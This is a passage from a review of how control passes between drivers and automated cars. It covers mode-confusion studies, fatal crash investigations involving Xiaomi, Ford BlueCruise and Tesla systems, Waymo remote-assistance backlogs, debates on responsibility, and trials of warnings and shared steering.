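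Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 drivers on a public highway. Several believed that the car was steering itself when it was only controlling its speed, or was doing nothing at all. They seldom discovered the mistake from the display, and instead found out when a researcher told them or the car did something unexpected. One man saw that the large blue Autopilot symbol was missing only after he noticed that he was having to steer. In another case, a driver missed an accidental deactivation even though the car had sounded an alert. None of these studies reports a crash, but a researcher was there to correct some of the drivers.

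Van der Ploeg and colleagues tested a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf, looking for problems. Its Level 3 mode works in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. On one drive, the mode had been on for only a few seconds when the traffic ahead pulled away and the car prompted the driver to take over. He was already in his lane with a gap opening ahead, so he pressed the accelerator to the floor. Nothing happened, because he was touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect his grip. For a moment he thought he had taken control, but the automation was still driving.

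The driver understood the request but was wrong about which movement would satisfy it. Other test drivers reached for the wheel first and had no trouble, probably because nothing in the traffic prompted them to accelerate. With a short message to grip the wheel, he would have known what was missing.

On another drive, the car displayed "Personal Pilot ending soon" as it approached roadworks, but showed no countdown. Personal Pilot is BMW's name for the Level 3 mode. The driver took the message as an early reminder and was surprised when the alarm followed. He happened to be watching the road and took over promptly, but someone reading a phone might have missed the message or assumed there was plenty of time.

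The testers made a kind of mode error themselves before they set off, when they concluded from the manual that the car would switch by itself from hands-on to hands-off Level 2 driving when conditions allowed. On the road, they found that the car only announced that hands-off mode was ready, and switched when the driver let go of the wheel. The driver therefore has to read the display to know whether letting go is the correct way to start hands-off mode or a breach of the rules of hands-on mode.

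### What owners say about their cars

Surveys reach thousands of people, including owners, whereas road studies involve a few dozen, most of them new to the car. Some surveys find misunderstandings more basic than any described so far. Mohammad and colleagues questioned 1,487 Americans whose cars, according to a published catalogue, had both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29% said it had no lane keeping. Although more owners were wrong about lane keeping, more were very or fully confident in their answer about it (78%, compared with 73% for cruise control).

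Since every car in the sample had both systems, the survey could detect owners who overlooked a feature, but not people who think they have one that they lack. The latter are in more danger. Many of the owners who were both wrong and unsure said they had never tried the system, so they may have had few chances to confuse its modes.

Other surveys test whether drivers overestimate what a system can do. Teoh's *What's in a name?* (2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, each of whom heard two of five brand names for Level 2 systems. Drivers were more likely to call each activity they were asked about safe while the system was on if it was called "Autopilot" than if it had any of the other names. In a survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the research firm J.D. Power, described in Streetsblog's *Study* (2021), 37% of drivers correctly understood what an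 autonomous car can and can't do. The share was lower among drivers who claimed to know a great deal and among Tesla owners, 32% of whom understood correctly.

Surveys like these test what drivers know about their systems in general, not whether they know which mode is active. Endsley, who pulled the wrong lever, would have passed any of them. But an owner who wrongly thinks her lane keeping can handle roadworks may never use it there. The surveys can show which beliefs would be dangerous on the road, but not how often drivers act on them.

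Worry is an even less direct measure of mode confusion. *Why did my car stop doing that?*, a poster from the Australian university QUT, warns that a sensor failure could drop a car to a lower level of automation and leave its driver confused about the mode. It reports that 56% to 67% of drivers in Australia, France and Sweden, depending on the country, would be worried about a technical failure. But drivers who are wrong about the mode usually feel fine because they don't know they are wrong. Worried drivers may even make fewer mistakes, because they may check the display more often.

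### Inferring what a driver believes

A car can record its own mode, but researchers have to estimate what the driver thinks it is. Van der Ploeg and colleagues review the ways of doing so, each of which has a weakness:

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What drivers say they understood, and how clear the display seemed | People misread questions and judge themselves poorly |
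| Driving performance | Slow reactions and errors when the mode changes | Tiredness and inattention have the same effects |
| Gaze, heart rate and skin response | Attention, effort and stress | The equipment can change how people behave |
| A second task | Whether the driver has less attention to spare | It measures workload, and can interrupt the driving |

Kurpiers and colleagues (2020) proposed using a questionnaire to test what a driver knows about each mode, then recording her gaze and driving to see whether she behaves as the active mode requires. Using both methods takes longer, but it can distinguish a driver who never learned the rules from one who knows them but has lost track of the mode.

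Even so, a driver's behaviour doesn't reliably show which mode she thinks is active. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver in Level 2 who answers a text message from her husband. She may think the car is in Level 3. Or she may know it is in Level 2 and decide that the message matters more, in which case she is misusing the system, not confused about it. Distraction, too much trust or a high workload could also explain her behaviour, and the Gothenburg researchers add habit. Conversely, a driver who wrongly thinks she is in Level 3 may still watch the road, by chance or because the display draws her eyes to it.

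Plum and Shi suggest that each of these paths has its own probability. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose 100 people are driving in Level 2, and 10 of them think it is Level 3. Eight of those 10 let go of the wheel. Of the 90 who know the mode, 18 also let go, out of habit or choice. A researcher who classed all 26 hands-off drivers as confused would be right about eight of them, or 31%. She would also miss the two confused drivers who kept hold of the wheel.

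A researcher could do better by asking each driver which mode was on. But on a public road she can't freeze the scene first, and the question may prompt the driver to glance at the mode icon. If she waits until the end of the drive, drivers may have forgotten what they believed or may give a neater account of it. Asking drivers to think aloud, as the Gothenburg researchers did, avoids some of these problems, but people don't mention a belief they have no reason to question.

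Plum and Shi's objection is strongest against counts of hands on and off the wheel. It is much weaker against the few cases in which drivers described their own confusion, such as the three people in Gothenburg who said they did not know which mode they were in, or the Tesla driver who explained how he had discovered that his car was not steering.

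## Crash and stoppage reports from automated road vehicles

In most of the road studies, a researcher sat in the car and could correct a driver who had misread the mode, but owners drive without that help. After a crash, investigators have to reconstruct the handover, or the lack of one, from the car's recorders, interviews and whatever data the manufacturer can supply.

### Seconds of warning in Anhui

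On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, killing three university students (Caixin Global, 2025). The car was in Navigate on Autopilot, a driver assistance mode, and roadworks had diverted traffic onto the opposite side of the road. *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* (Zhu) gives this timeline from data that Xiaomi released.

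| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The assistance mode comes on, at 116 km/h. |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction alert. |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel. |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow down. |
| 22:44:25 | The driver steers left, with the brake pedal at 31%. |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers slightly right, with the brake pedal at 38%. |
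| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at an estimated 97 km/h. |

The driver acted about a second after the warning, and the impact came two to four seconds after the warning. Xiaomi gave the times in whole seconds, so each interval could be off by almost a second.

A one-second response is faster than the average takeover time in experiments, which is 2.72 seconds. Fortune (2025) reports that the driver had apparently not been holding the wheel earlier in the drive, but by the last warning the driver may have been holding it or have already seen the barrier.

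The quick response may not have been enough to avoid a crash. The car slowed from 116 to 97 km/h before the impact, covering about 60 metres if the impact came two seconds after the warning and about 120 metres if it came after four. A driver who reacted in one second and then braked very hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would have needed just under 100 metres to stop. The driver could therefore have stopped in time only if the interval was closer to four seconds than two.

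This looks like an unfair transition, because even four seconds is less than the shortest time budget researchers usually recommend. But the driver was supposed to be supervising the car, so the time available began when the barrier or the roadworks signs came into view. The timeline doesn't show when that was, or whether the car kept braking once the driver intervened.

Xiaomi also has a stake in how people interpret the sequence of events. It handed its data to the police, but the car's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, was sceptical of the company's public statement.

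### Control given up in the last second

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, found that in crashes it investigated, Tesla's Autopilot often gave up control less than a second before impact. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 30 metres in a second. A driver who braked very hard from the start of that second would still hit a stationary lorry at about 76 km/h. Without earlier warning, this would be an extremely unfair transfer of control.

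But the timing alone doesn't show that she had no earlier notice. Suppose the automation detects the lorry late and switches itself off, giving a driver who was reading half a second to act. The recorder shows Autopilot ending just before the impact. It would show the same if she had looked up, seen the lorry and taken control herself by braking too late, because braking also cancels Autopilot. It would also show the same if she had watched the lorry the whole time, expecting the car to stop, as some drivers apparently did in the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, and braked only when she realised that it wouldn't.

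The cause of the crash also came before the last second. The sensors may have missed the lorry, the driver may have looked away, or the designer may have let her use the system on a road it could not handle. To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs to know what switched the automation off, when the lorry became visible, what the driver was looking at and whether the car had warned her.

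If a manufacturer had the automation switch off at the last moment before a crash, that would not keep the crash out of US federal records. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), manufacturers must report a serious crash they learn about if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it. The rule also covers crashes in which the driver had been steering by hand for 20 seconds or more, so a crash's presence in the federal records does not show that automation caused it.

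### Supervision without a handover

The NTSB report covers two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they watch the road. In the first, on the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 120 km/h hit a stationary Honda in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

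The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds of travel. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes, but the Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. His glances at the road in between lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

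A camera in the car monitored the driver's gaze. It had triggered alerts to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. But during the last five seconds the system classed him as attentive, because any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more restarted its timer. Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert.

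The automation did little to help the driver. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary sudden braking is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not mention the limit. The emergency braking system was on but did not trigger braking. The module that would have recorded a collision warning stored no data from the crash, and the driver did not remember any alerts.

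The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It did not establish mode confusion, and there is good evidence that the driver knew which mode was active. He told the police that BlueCruise was on. Earlier in the drive, the car had twice switched from its hands-free mode to one that requires hands on the wheel, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds of the alert.

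He may still have been wrong about what the mode could do. The NTSB concluded that he understood the system and its limits, partly because he had bought the car new and driven it for more than 11,000 miles. But an owner can drive that far without approaching a stopped car at 120 km/h. The experienced pilots Sarter and Woods studied also had gaps in their knowledge that routine flying had never exposed. If he expected BlueCruise to slow down for the Honda, this was mode confusion of the second kind, about what the mode does. That he expected this is only an inference, and he declined through his lawyer to let the NTSB interview him.

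The second crash happened eight days later in Philadelphia, when another Mach-E in the same hands-free mode hit a stationary car, killing two people. The Mach-E was travelling at about 116 km/h through roadworks with a 72 km/h limit. Its sensors registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before the impact. The system requested a collision warning during the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to take over, and the NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it.

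Tesla drivers may have had a similar problem in bad weather. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA has stepped up an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas. Crashes in fog and other poor visibility prompted the investigation. In these crashes, the self-driving feature did not alert drivers to take control. These would be silent failures, which are harder to excuse than cases where the system gave an alert and the driver missed it.

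### The accelerator in Katy

The best candidate for mode confusion among the recent crashes is one in which the driver had apparently taken over from the software, perhaps without knowing it. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary report found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that he pressed the pedal all the way down.

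If he believed the car was still driving itself, he was confused about the mode. That belief would be uncommon but not unknown: in the survey by Kim and colleagues, about one in seven respondents did not expect pressing the accelerator in Level 2 to give the driver control of the speed.

There are simpler explanations, though. He may have known he was intervening but pressed the accelerator when he meant to brake. He may also have remembered switching the software on but forgotten what followed, or have wanted to avoid blame. The pedal data are strong evidence that he pressed the accelerator, but they don't show why, and a driver's statement to police after a fatal crash is weak evidence of what he believed ten seconds before it.

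### Cars that stop and wait for an answer

A car with nobody in the driver's seat has to hand over to someone elsewhere. Waymo's driverless taxis can send requests for help to remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, these requests queued up and Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

Remote assistance of this kind transfers a decision, whereas a takeover in an ordinary car transfers control of the wheel and pedals. For example, a car that reaches a dark traffic light might be able to treat the junction as an all-way stop but request confirmation from a person before it sets off. While it waits, it still controls its steering and brakes, but it won't move until someone answers, and the person who could answer hasn't reached the request yet. The car is stuck in transition, even though its equipment is working and nobody has made a mistake.

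Requests for remote help can quickly form a long queue, as a made-up example shows. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day they get 5 a minute and answer at once. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights at many junctions, and requests rise to 30 a minute. The queue grows by 10 requests a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will stand still for seven and a half minutes. Stopped cars may also block others, which then send requests too.

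Staffing for the average day therefore leaves too few people on the days when the cars need the most help. Stopping is a sensible fallback for a single car on a quiet street, but when dozens of cars stop at once they block traffic, possibly including fire engines.

The operator could keep more staff on call or reduce the number of requests. To reduce requests, it could tell the cars about the power cut and let them cross dark junctions without asking. If requests fell to 15 a minute, the staff in this example would clear the backlog in half an hour. But somebody presumably added the confirmation because they thought a car might misjudge a dark junction, and dropping it would remove a check on the car's judgement.

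Cars with drivers can also stop when nobody responds. If a BlueCruise driver ignores every alert to look at the road, the car slows to 10 km/h, or stops completely if it cannot detect the lane lines. This could protect a driver who has fainted, but it leaves a very slow or stationary car in a traffic lane. Both BlueCruise crashes involved stationary cars in traffic lanes at night, and the NTSB thought the Fords' collision avoidance systems probably could not handle such cars at the speeds involved. A car that stops because its driver is unresponsive can therefore become a hazard that another car fails to detect.

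In China in September 2025, a drunk man named Wang switched on his car's driver assistance, used an illegal accessory to defeat its monitoring, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for 20 minutes before it stopped, according to *读懂最高法新规* (安, 2026), a Chinese guide to new court rules on AI. Nobody was in the driver's seat to respond to any takeover request, and the accessory prevented the car from detecting this. A court convicted Wang of dangerous driving and sentenced him to a month and a half in detention.

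### Responsibility without ability

Wang's guilt is easy to accept, because he had made himself unable to drive. It is harder to say what a sober driver owes when the automation itself has made her less able to respond. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, argue that such drivers can be responsible for a task they are unable to perform:

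1. Manufacturers and the law require the driver to monitor the automation and intervene when it fails.
2. People who only monitor lose awareness of the situation and react more slowly, even if they are trying to pay attention.
3. Drivers therefore often cannot intervene in time.
4. They remain responsible all the same, so responsibility and ability have come apart.

Their remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea that philosophers first developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. Its "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the reason to brake for a pedestrian. Its "tracing" condition requires at least one person, such as a driver or designer, to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does. A hand on the wheel is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting both conditions.

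Calvert and colleagues applied these conditions to three crashes, including one in Arizona in March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. The automation detected her six seconds before impact, and at 1.3 seconds it determined that the car needed to brake. Uber had disabled emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the operator to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert her. The operator was distracted and braked less than a second before the collision.

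The tracking condition explains less in this argument than it appears to. Any car that fails to brake for a person has failed to respond to a human reason, even an ordinary car whose brakes fail, so the condition only separates crashes from non-crashes. The tracing condition is more useful because an investigator can ask who understood the system's limits and whether that person could do anything about them.

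Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, add that responsibility includes both blame after the event and "active responsibility", the capacity to meet one's obligations. A driver who lacked that capacity may still be liable in court. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), a report on a workshop of 11 experts, makes the same point when it distinguishes nominal liability from real responsibility.

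The argument depends on what "unable" means. In Anhui, the driver probably could not have stopped after the warning, or could have done so only with near-perfect braking. If that warning was the first sign of danger, the argument fully applies. But if the roadworks were visible much earlier, the driver was unable to respond only because of earlier inattention, and the question is then whether someone could reasonably be expected to stay alert for the 17 minutes the mode had been on.

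The San Antonio driver had 12 seconds in which he could have looked up properly, and the driver ahead of him avoided the same car, so the NTSB was right to say that he had adequate opportunity to act. Calvert and colleagues would reply that his inattention was predictable, because drivers as a group cannot supervise reliable automation well for long, even if any one of them could look up at any given moment. These claims can both be true. It is reasonable to hold the driver responsible for not looking up, and to hold Ford partly responsible as well, because inattention was predictable and its monitoring system accepted glances of a fifth of a second.

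The argument is weakest for the Philadelphia driver. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was around twice the legal limit, and prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was still pending when Newsday reported on it. She could hardly respond to a stopped car, but she had chosen to drink and drive. Her car still added to the danger by letting her set a speed far above the limit in the roadworks. Its gaze camera also classified her as watching the road while she held what looked like a phone in front of her.

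The driver in Katy had full physical control of the car, and if he was confused, he lacked only knowledge. The Waymo cars had no driver, and their remote staff had the authority to answer requests for help but not the capacity, because requests were queuing. The company decided how many people to employ and when its cars should ask for help, so both responsibility and ability rest with the company. Removing the driver can make responsibility easier to trace, provided that the company operating the cars accepts it.

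Courts can divide responsibility between drivers and manufacturers, which answers the objection that excusing drivers would encourage them to pay even less attention. Under a September 2026 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, a victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer if a defect and the driver's fault together caused the harm. 安 explains that each then pays according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are hard to determine. The court also held that driver assistance does not replace the driver, so a drunk driver cannot escape criminal liability by switching it on.

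Dividing liability gives manufacturers a reason to improve their monitoring and warnings, but it doesn't by itself help a driver respond in two seconds. A defect claim also requires proof that the car was defective, and a system that worked as designed may not be.

### What crash data leave out

A victim who wants to prove a defect needs data that the manufacturer may hold or may never have recorded. In San Antonio, the module that records the most data about BlueCruise stored nothing about the crash. In Philadelphia, it stored only the last two seconds, too little to show whether a car ahead had hidden the stopped vehicles from the driver until the last moment. The NTSB needed Ford's help even to establish that BlueCruise was on. US rules require recorders to store basic data such as speed, but don't require them to store anything about automation.

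Some crashes are never reported to the regulator. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford's cars did send it data, but the data did not show whether the airbags had deployed.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes or other incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. These counts do not show how often one company's cars crash relative to the other's. Tesla detected 83% of its incidents through data that its cars sent automatically, so it finds crashes that other companies may miss. The two companies also have different numbers of cars on the road, and their owners may drive very different distances with the systems on.

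The most obvious gap in the reports is how far people drove with the automation on, which is needed to turn a count of crashes into a rate. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those distances, and in 2026 it closed the recommendation, judging that NHTSA had handled it unacceptably.

Comparing the crash rate per kilometre of BlueCruise's hands-free mode with that of manual driving on all roads would make the system look safer than it is, because drivers use the mode on mapped highways, where the traffic all goes the same way. The NTSB cites a more careful study in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features. After allowing for differences such as headlights, the institute found that the cars with Level 2 did not have a lower crash rate. The result is about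 the whole system rather than handovers, but it is a reason to doubt that adding automatic steering makes up for the supervision problems it brings.

Crash data, like aircraft accident reports, leave out the handovers that succeed, so they cannot show how often a takeover request ends in a crash. Ten crashes after takeover requests would be one in a hundred if drivers received 1,000 requests over the same period, but one in a hundred thousand if they received a million. The data also leave out near misses, such as when a driver looks up just in time because a passenger shouts.

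A car's recorder, like an aircraft's, also does not record what the person at the controls believed. If it stored the active mode and every alert, investigators in Katy might establish exactly when the accelerator overrode the automation, but they would still have to rely on the driver's account to learn whether he knew it had.

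## Trials of remedies and the rules for handing over control

A crash report can suggest a remedy, such as an earlier warning, but researchers can only find out whether it works by comparing drivers who have it with drivers who don't. Most trials so far have used simulators or cars that another person was secretly or openly driving, so they provide more evidence about what drivers notice and prefer than about crashes.

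### Against unfair transitions: earlier and clearer warnings

The simplest way to make a transfer fairer is to give the driver more notice. If the car can predict where its automation will stop working, it can show her how long she has before she must take over.

MEDIATOR, a European research project that ran from 2019 to 2023, built such a display. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 50 drivers in Sweden. Participants sat on the left of a right-hand-drive Jeep, behind a dummy steering wheel and pedals, while someone in the right-hand seat drove. They travelled a one-hour route twice, on separate days. On one day, the car showed how long the current mode would last, explained why a takeover was coming and warned participants who looked away for too long. On the other day, it relied mainly on simple icons and sounds.

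At one point the automation gave up control just before a roundabout. The car beeped on both days, but only the MEDIATOR version displayed a message that the lane markings had deteriorated. Overall, participants understood its takeovers better and liked them more. This supports explaining handovers, an idea Wiehr and colleagues had proposed to test in a simulator. But because the controls were dummies, the trial could not show whether anyone would have driven through the roundabout more safely.

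Other signals are meant for drivers who aren't looking at a screen. Van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines safe HMI design*, recommend that an urgent request reach the driver through sight, sound and touch at once. In their design, steering-wheel lights count down to the transfer and the seatbelt pulls in an emergency. A driver who misses a chime because of loud music may still feel the belt. The guidelines report that the pull was effective, but the Swedish trial compared two complete packages, so it cannot show how much any single signal contributed.

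The project also tested displays of the automation's reliability, which it calls "fitness". Drivers preferred being told the automation's status to being told what to do. That preference may not be a good guide to safety, because a driver can know that the automation is performing poorly and still not realise that she has to look up. The guidelines recommend also telling drivers, especially inexperienced ones, what to do.

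In another Swedish trial, seven professional drivers each made ten drives over several weeks in a car with real Level 2 automation. They looked at the display less as time went on. They may have learned to read it quickly, or they may have begun to ignore it, which would be a problem. They rated the system as fairly reliable, although its distraction warnings were too sensitive. Fiorentino and colleagues warn that results from such a small group may not apply to other drivers.

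### Returning the steering gradually

Even with plenty of notice, a driver may steer badly at first. The car could help by continuing to steer for a few seconds and reducing its assistance in steps. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, tested this with 16 drivers in a desktop simulator.

Each driver made 12 motorway drives. In each, the car drove itself for five minutes while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. In some drives, a voice then asked the driver to take over. In the others, the driver took over unprompted after completing 280 searches. To take control, drivers had to hold the wheel and press a button. The car kept controlling its speed, and for the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds it gave strong, weak or no steering assistance.

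| | Driver took over without a request | Car asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the driver requested control | 9.5 s | 5.0 s |
| Steering effort under strong assistance | 146 Nm/s | 100 Nm/s |
| Steering effort under weak or no assistance | 92 Nm/s | 87 Nm/s |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Drivers who initiated the transfer took longer to complete it, then steered harder against strong assistance. Those who responded to a request were more willing to let the car guide them. This fits Lu and de Winter's rule that whoever asks for control is usually more ready for it. The experiment is a weak test of that rule, though, because the researchers told the drivers who initiated transfers to do so after a fixed number of searches, rather than letting them choose when.

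Next, a message on the road told the drivers to change lanes, sometimes with another car in their blind spot. The crash rate after a 15-second transfer was 50% lower than after a 2-second transfer and 32.5% lower than after a 7-second one. The actual rates probably mean little outside this simulator, because its single screen limited drivers' view of their surroundings and they had to rely partly on feeling the wheel resist.

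One version of the remedy, which gave strong assistance at first and then none, seems to have caused a different failure. When the car had asked for the takeover, half of the participants wandered more in their lane with this version. Maggi and colleagues suspect that these drivers thought the car was still responsible for steering, which would be mode confusion. Asking the drivers who was in charge did little to settle this, because they reported having most of the authority whatever the car was doing.

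In later experiments, Maggi (2022, *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority*) found that strong assistance helped most in the first 5 seconds after the car asked for a takeover. Drivers could cope with a lane change only after about 10 seconds. When drivers started the transfer themselves, assistance did not help and sometimes led to a struggle over the steering. A car's level of assistance should therefore depend partly on who started the transfer.

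These transfers were all unhurried. If a driver has to swerve around a crash, a car that is still holding its lane firmly would work against her steering, as the autopilot worked against the pilots at Nagoya.

### Should drivers and cars share control all the time?

Gradual return is a temporary form of shared control. Some researchers would share control permanently, to avoid sudden transfers that could go wrong. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out the arguments for and against this.

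Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which the steering wheel pushes the driver's hands towards the path the automation has chosen. The driver can follow the push or resist it without switching the system off. He reasons that drivers should never stop steering as long as they are responsible for being ready to intervene at any moment. His best evidence is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over left the road.

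De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a bend is rare, and that people who stay involved can still make mistakes. The benefits of shared steering in ordinary driving are small. In one simulator study, drivers strayed from the centre of a narrow lane by an average of 7.4 centimetres with shared steering and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113 km/h compared with 106.

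His strongest evidence comes from a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020), in which drivers had to steer to avoid a pedestrian in an emergency. He uses its results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%.

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
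| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

The automation crashes only when it steers the wrong way. Sharing control does worse because it still needs useful input from a driver who has almost no time to give it.

Abbink wants to leave emergency systems out of the comparison because no driver relies on them for ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of excluding an inconvenient counterexample. Abbink has the stronger argument on handovers, because emergency steering acts only for a moment and doesn't require anyone to have supervised it for the previous half hour. The study gives a good reason to let a car take control from a driver in an emergency, but little evidence about whether the driver can take it back.

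The argument for sharing control is also incomplete. Petermeijer points to the lack of much evidence that it keeps drivers mentally engaged, since someone can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. Many of the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments had their hands on the wheel. De Winter adds that a driver who follows the guidance closely may feel no force, and so may not know whether the system is on.

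Few experiments have directly compared traded control with shared control. Petermeijer and colleagues ran one on a test track. The automation steered too close to a parked car, and drivers with traded control switched it off by taking over. Drivers with shared control corrected the steering but felt the wheel push back. Drivers preferred shared control in this situation, although both could be annoying.

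Petermeijer concludes that traded control suits simple roads where the car can give early warning and stop safely by itself, and that shared control suits more complicated conditions in which the automation may fail without warning. In the most complicated settings, such as busy city centres, the driver would have to drive by hand. This division is a hypothesis, and better automation would change which conditions suit each way of driving.

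Abbink and de Winter agree more than their debate suggests. Abbink accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is on. He objects mainly to systems that steer while the driver remains responsible, such as the hands-free Level 2 mode in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. This objection is strong because people are bad at supervising reliable automation.

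### Against stuck transitions: timeouts and the fitness plane

If a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car needs another way to end the transfer, usually a timeout followed by a stop. According to the manual of the BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues tested, the car gives an advance warning with a countdown, then two increasingly urgent warnings, and makes an emergency stop if the driver still doesn't respond. This prevents the request from continuing indefinitely, but it may leave the car stationary in traffic.

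MEDIATOR's approach was to monitor the driver and the automation and give control to whichever was fitter to drive. Van Nes and colleagues chart this as a "fitness plane", with the driver's fitness on one axis, the automation's on the other, and different actions for each of the four corners.

| | Automation is fit | Automation is unfit |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver is fit** | Either can drive, and the driver chooses. | The driver takes control, for example when heavy rain disrupts the sensors. |
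| **Driver is unfit** | The automation takes control or offers to, for example when a phone message distracts the driver. | The car makes a safe stop. |

The automation can also be partly fit, if it can control speed but not steering. The fitness required depends on the road, so van Nes and colleagues add driving context as a third dimension. A slightly tired driver may be fit enough for an empty motorway but not for a snowy junction.

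The plane sets a minimum standard for each party as well as comparing their fitness, so "whoever is fitter" is a misleading summary of the idea. A drowsy driver may well be fitter than a car whose cameras are covered in snow, but she is still unfit to drive, and comparing the two is no help if neither meets the minimum.

Van Nes and colleagues consider the stop in that situation a poor outcome and want cars designed so that the situation does not arise. For example, a car that will leave its operational design domain in ten minutes could wake a resting driver while it can still drive safely. If she does not wake up properly, the car has time to find somewhere better to stop than a motorway lane.

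The plane still leaves a trade-off between waiting for proof that the driver is ready and releasing control too soon, which now depends on the threshold for calling her fit. If the car wrongly classifies a driver as unfit, it may resist her when she needs control. Van Grondelle and colleagues describe a gear selector that pushes back when the driver chooses a mode the system advises against, and blocks modes that are unavailable. If she persists, the car might limit its speed or acceleration. Rewards for compliance, such as parking benefits, worked better than such penalties. Neither would help much in an emergency, when a selector that resists a fit driver could leave her stuck in the wrong mode.

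### What the MEDIATOR trials found

The project tested its ideas on more than 200 people in six prototypes, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a summary on the European Commission's research site. In the 50-driver trial in Sweden, the MEDIATOR system reduced both the total time participants were distracted and the length of their longest unbroken distraction. The reduction in the longest distraction may matter more, because a driver who keeps looking up has some chance of following the traffic. But the comparison system had no distraction warnings, so the trial can't show whether the countdown and the mode displays added anything to the effect of an ordinary warning.

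The system did not change how fatigue developed, though its alerts somewhat reduced fatigue caused by a monotonous task. They did not reduce fatigue caused by lack of sleep. This is a serious limitation for the fitness plane, because a car can't count on restoring a sleepy driver's fitness just by warning her. In a separate simulator study, the project offered drivers a trivia game to prevent boredom. The game did not affect fatigue either, but it seemed to help drivers keep track of the situation.

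Participants in the Swedish trial gave both systems a middling usability score of 73 out of 100, but the ratings varied with age. In a statistical model, the MEDIATOR system had an advantage of 23.4 points, minus 0.63 points for each year of the driver's age. If the model used age in ordinary years, the advantage would disappear at about 37, and drivers older than that would find the simpler system easier to use.

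The road trials did not test the most important case, in which neither the driver nor the automation is fit to drive. None of the project's ten standard situations ended in a safe stop for that reason, although the system's decision-making software was supposed to be able to enforce emergency actions. The Swedish trial came closest near the end of the route, when the car was about to leave a mode in which participants could sleep. If a participant was too tired to go on, the car displayed a message asking for a break. A researcher then told the participant to carry on with the experiment, which was reasonable because somebody else was driving.

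CORDIS also reports that the system could reduce distraction by up to 40% and could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions in Germany in 2019. The collision figure assumes that the system is 50% effective, so it is not evidence that the system works.

### Against mode confusion: fewer modes and consistent exits

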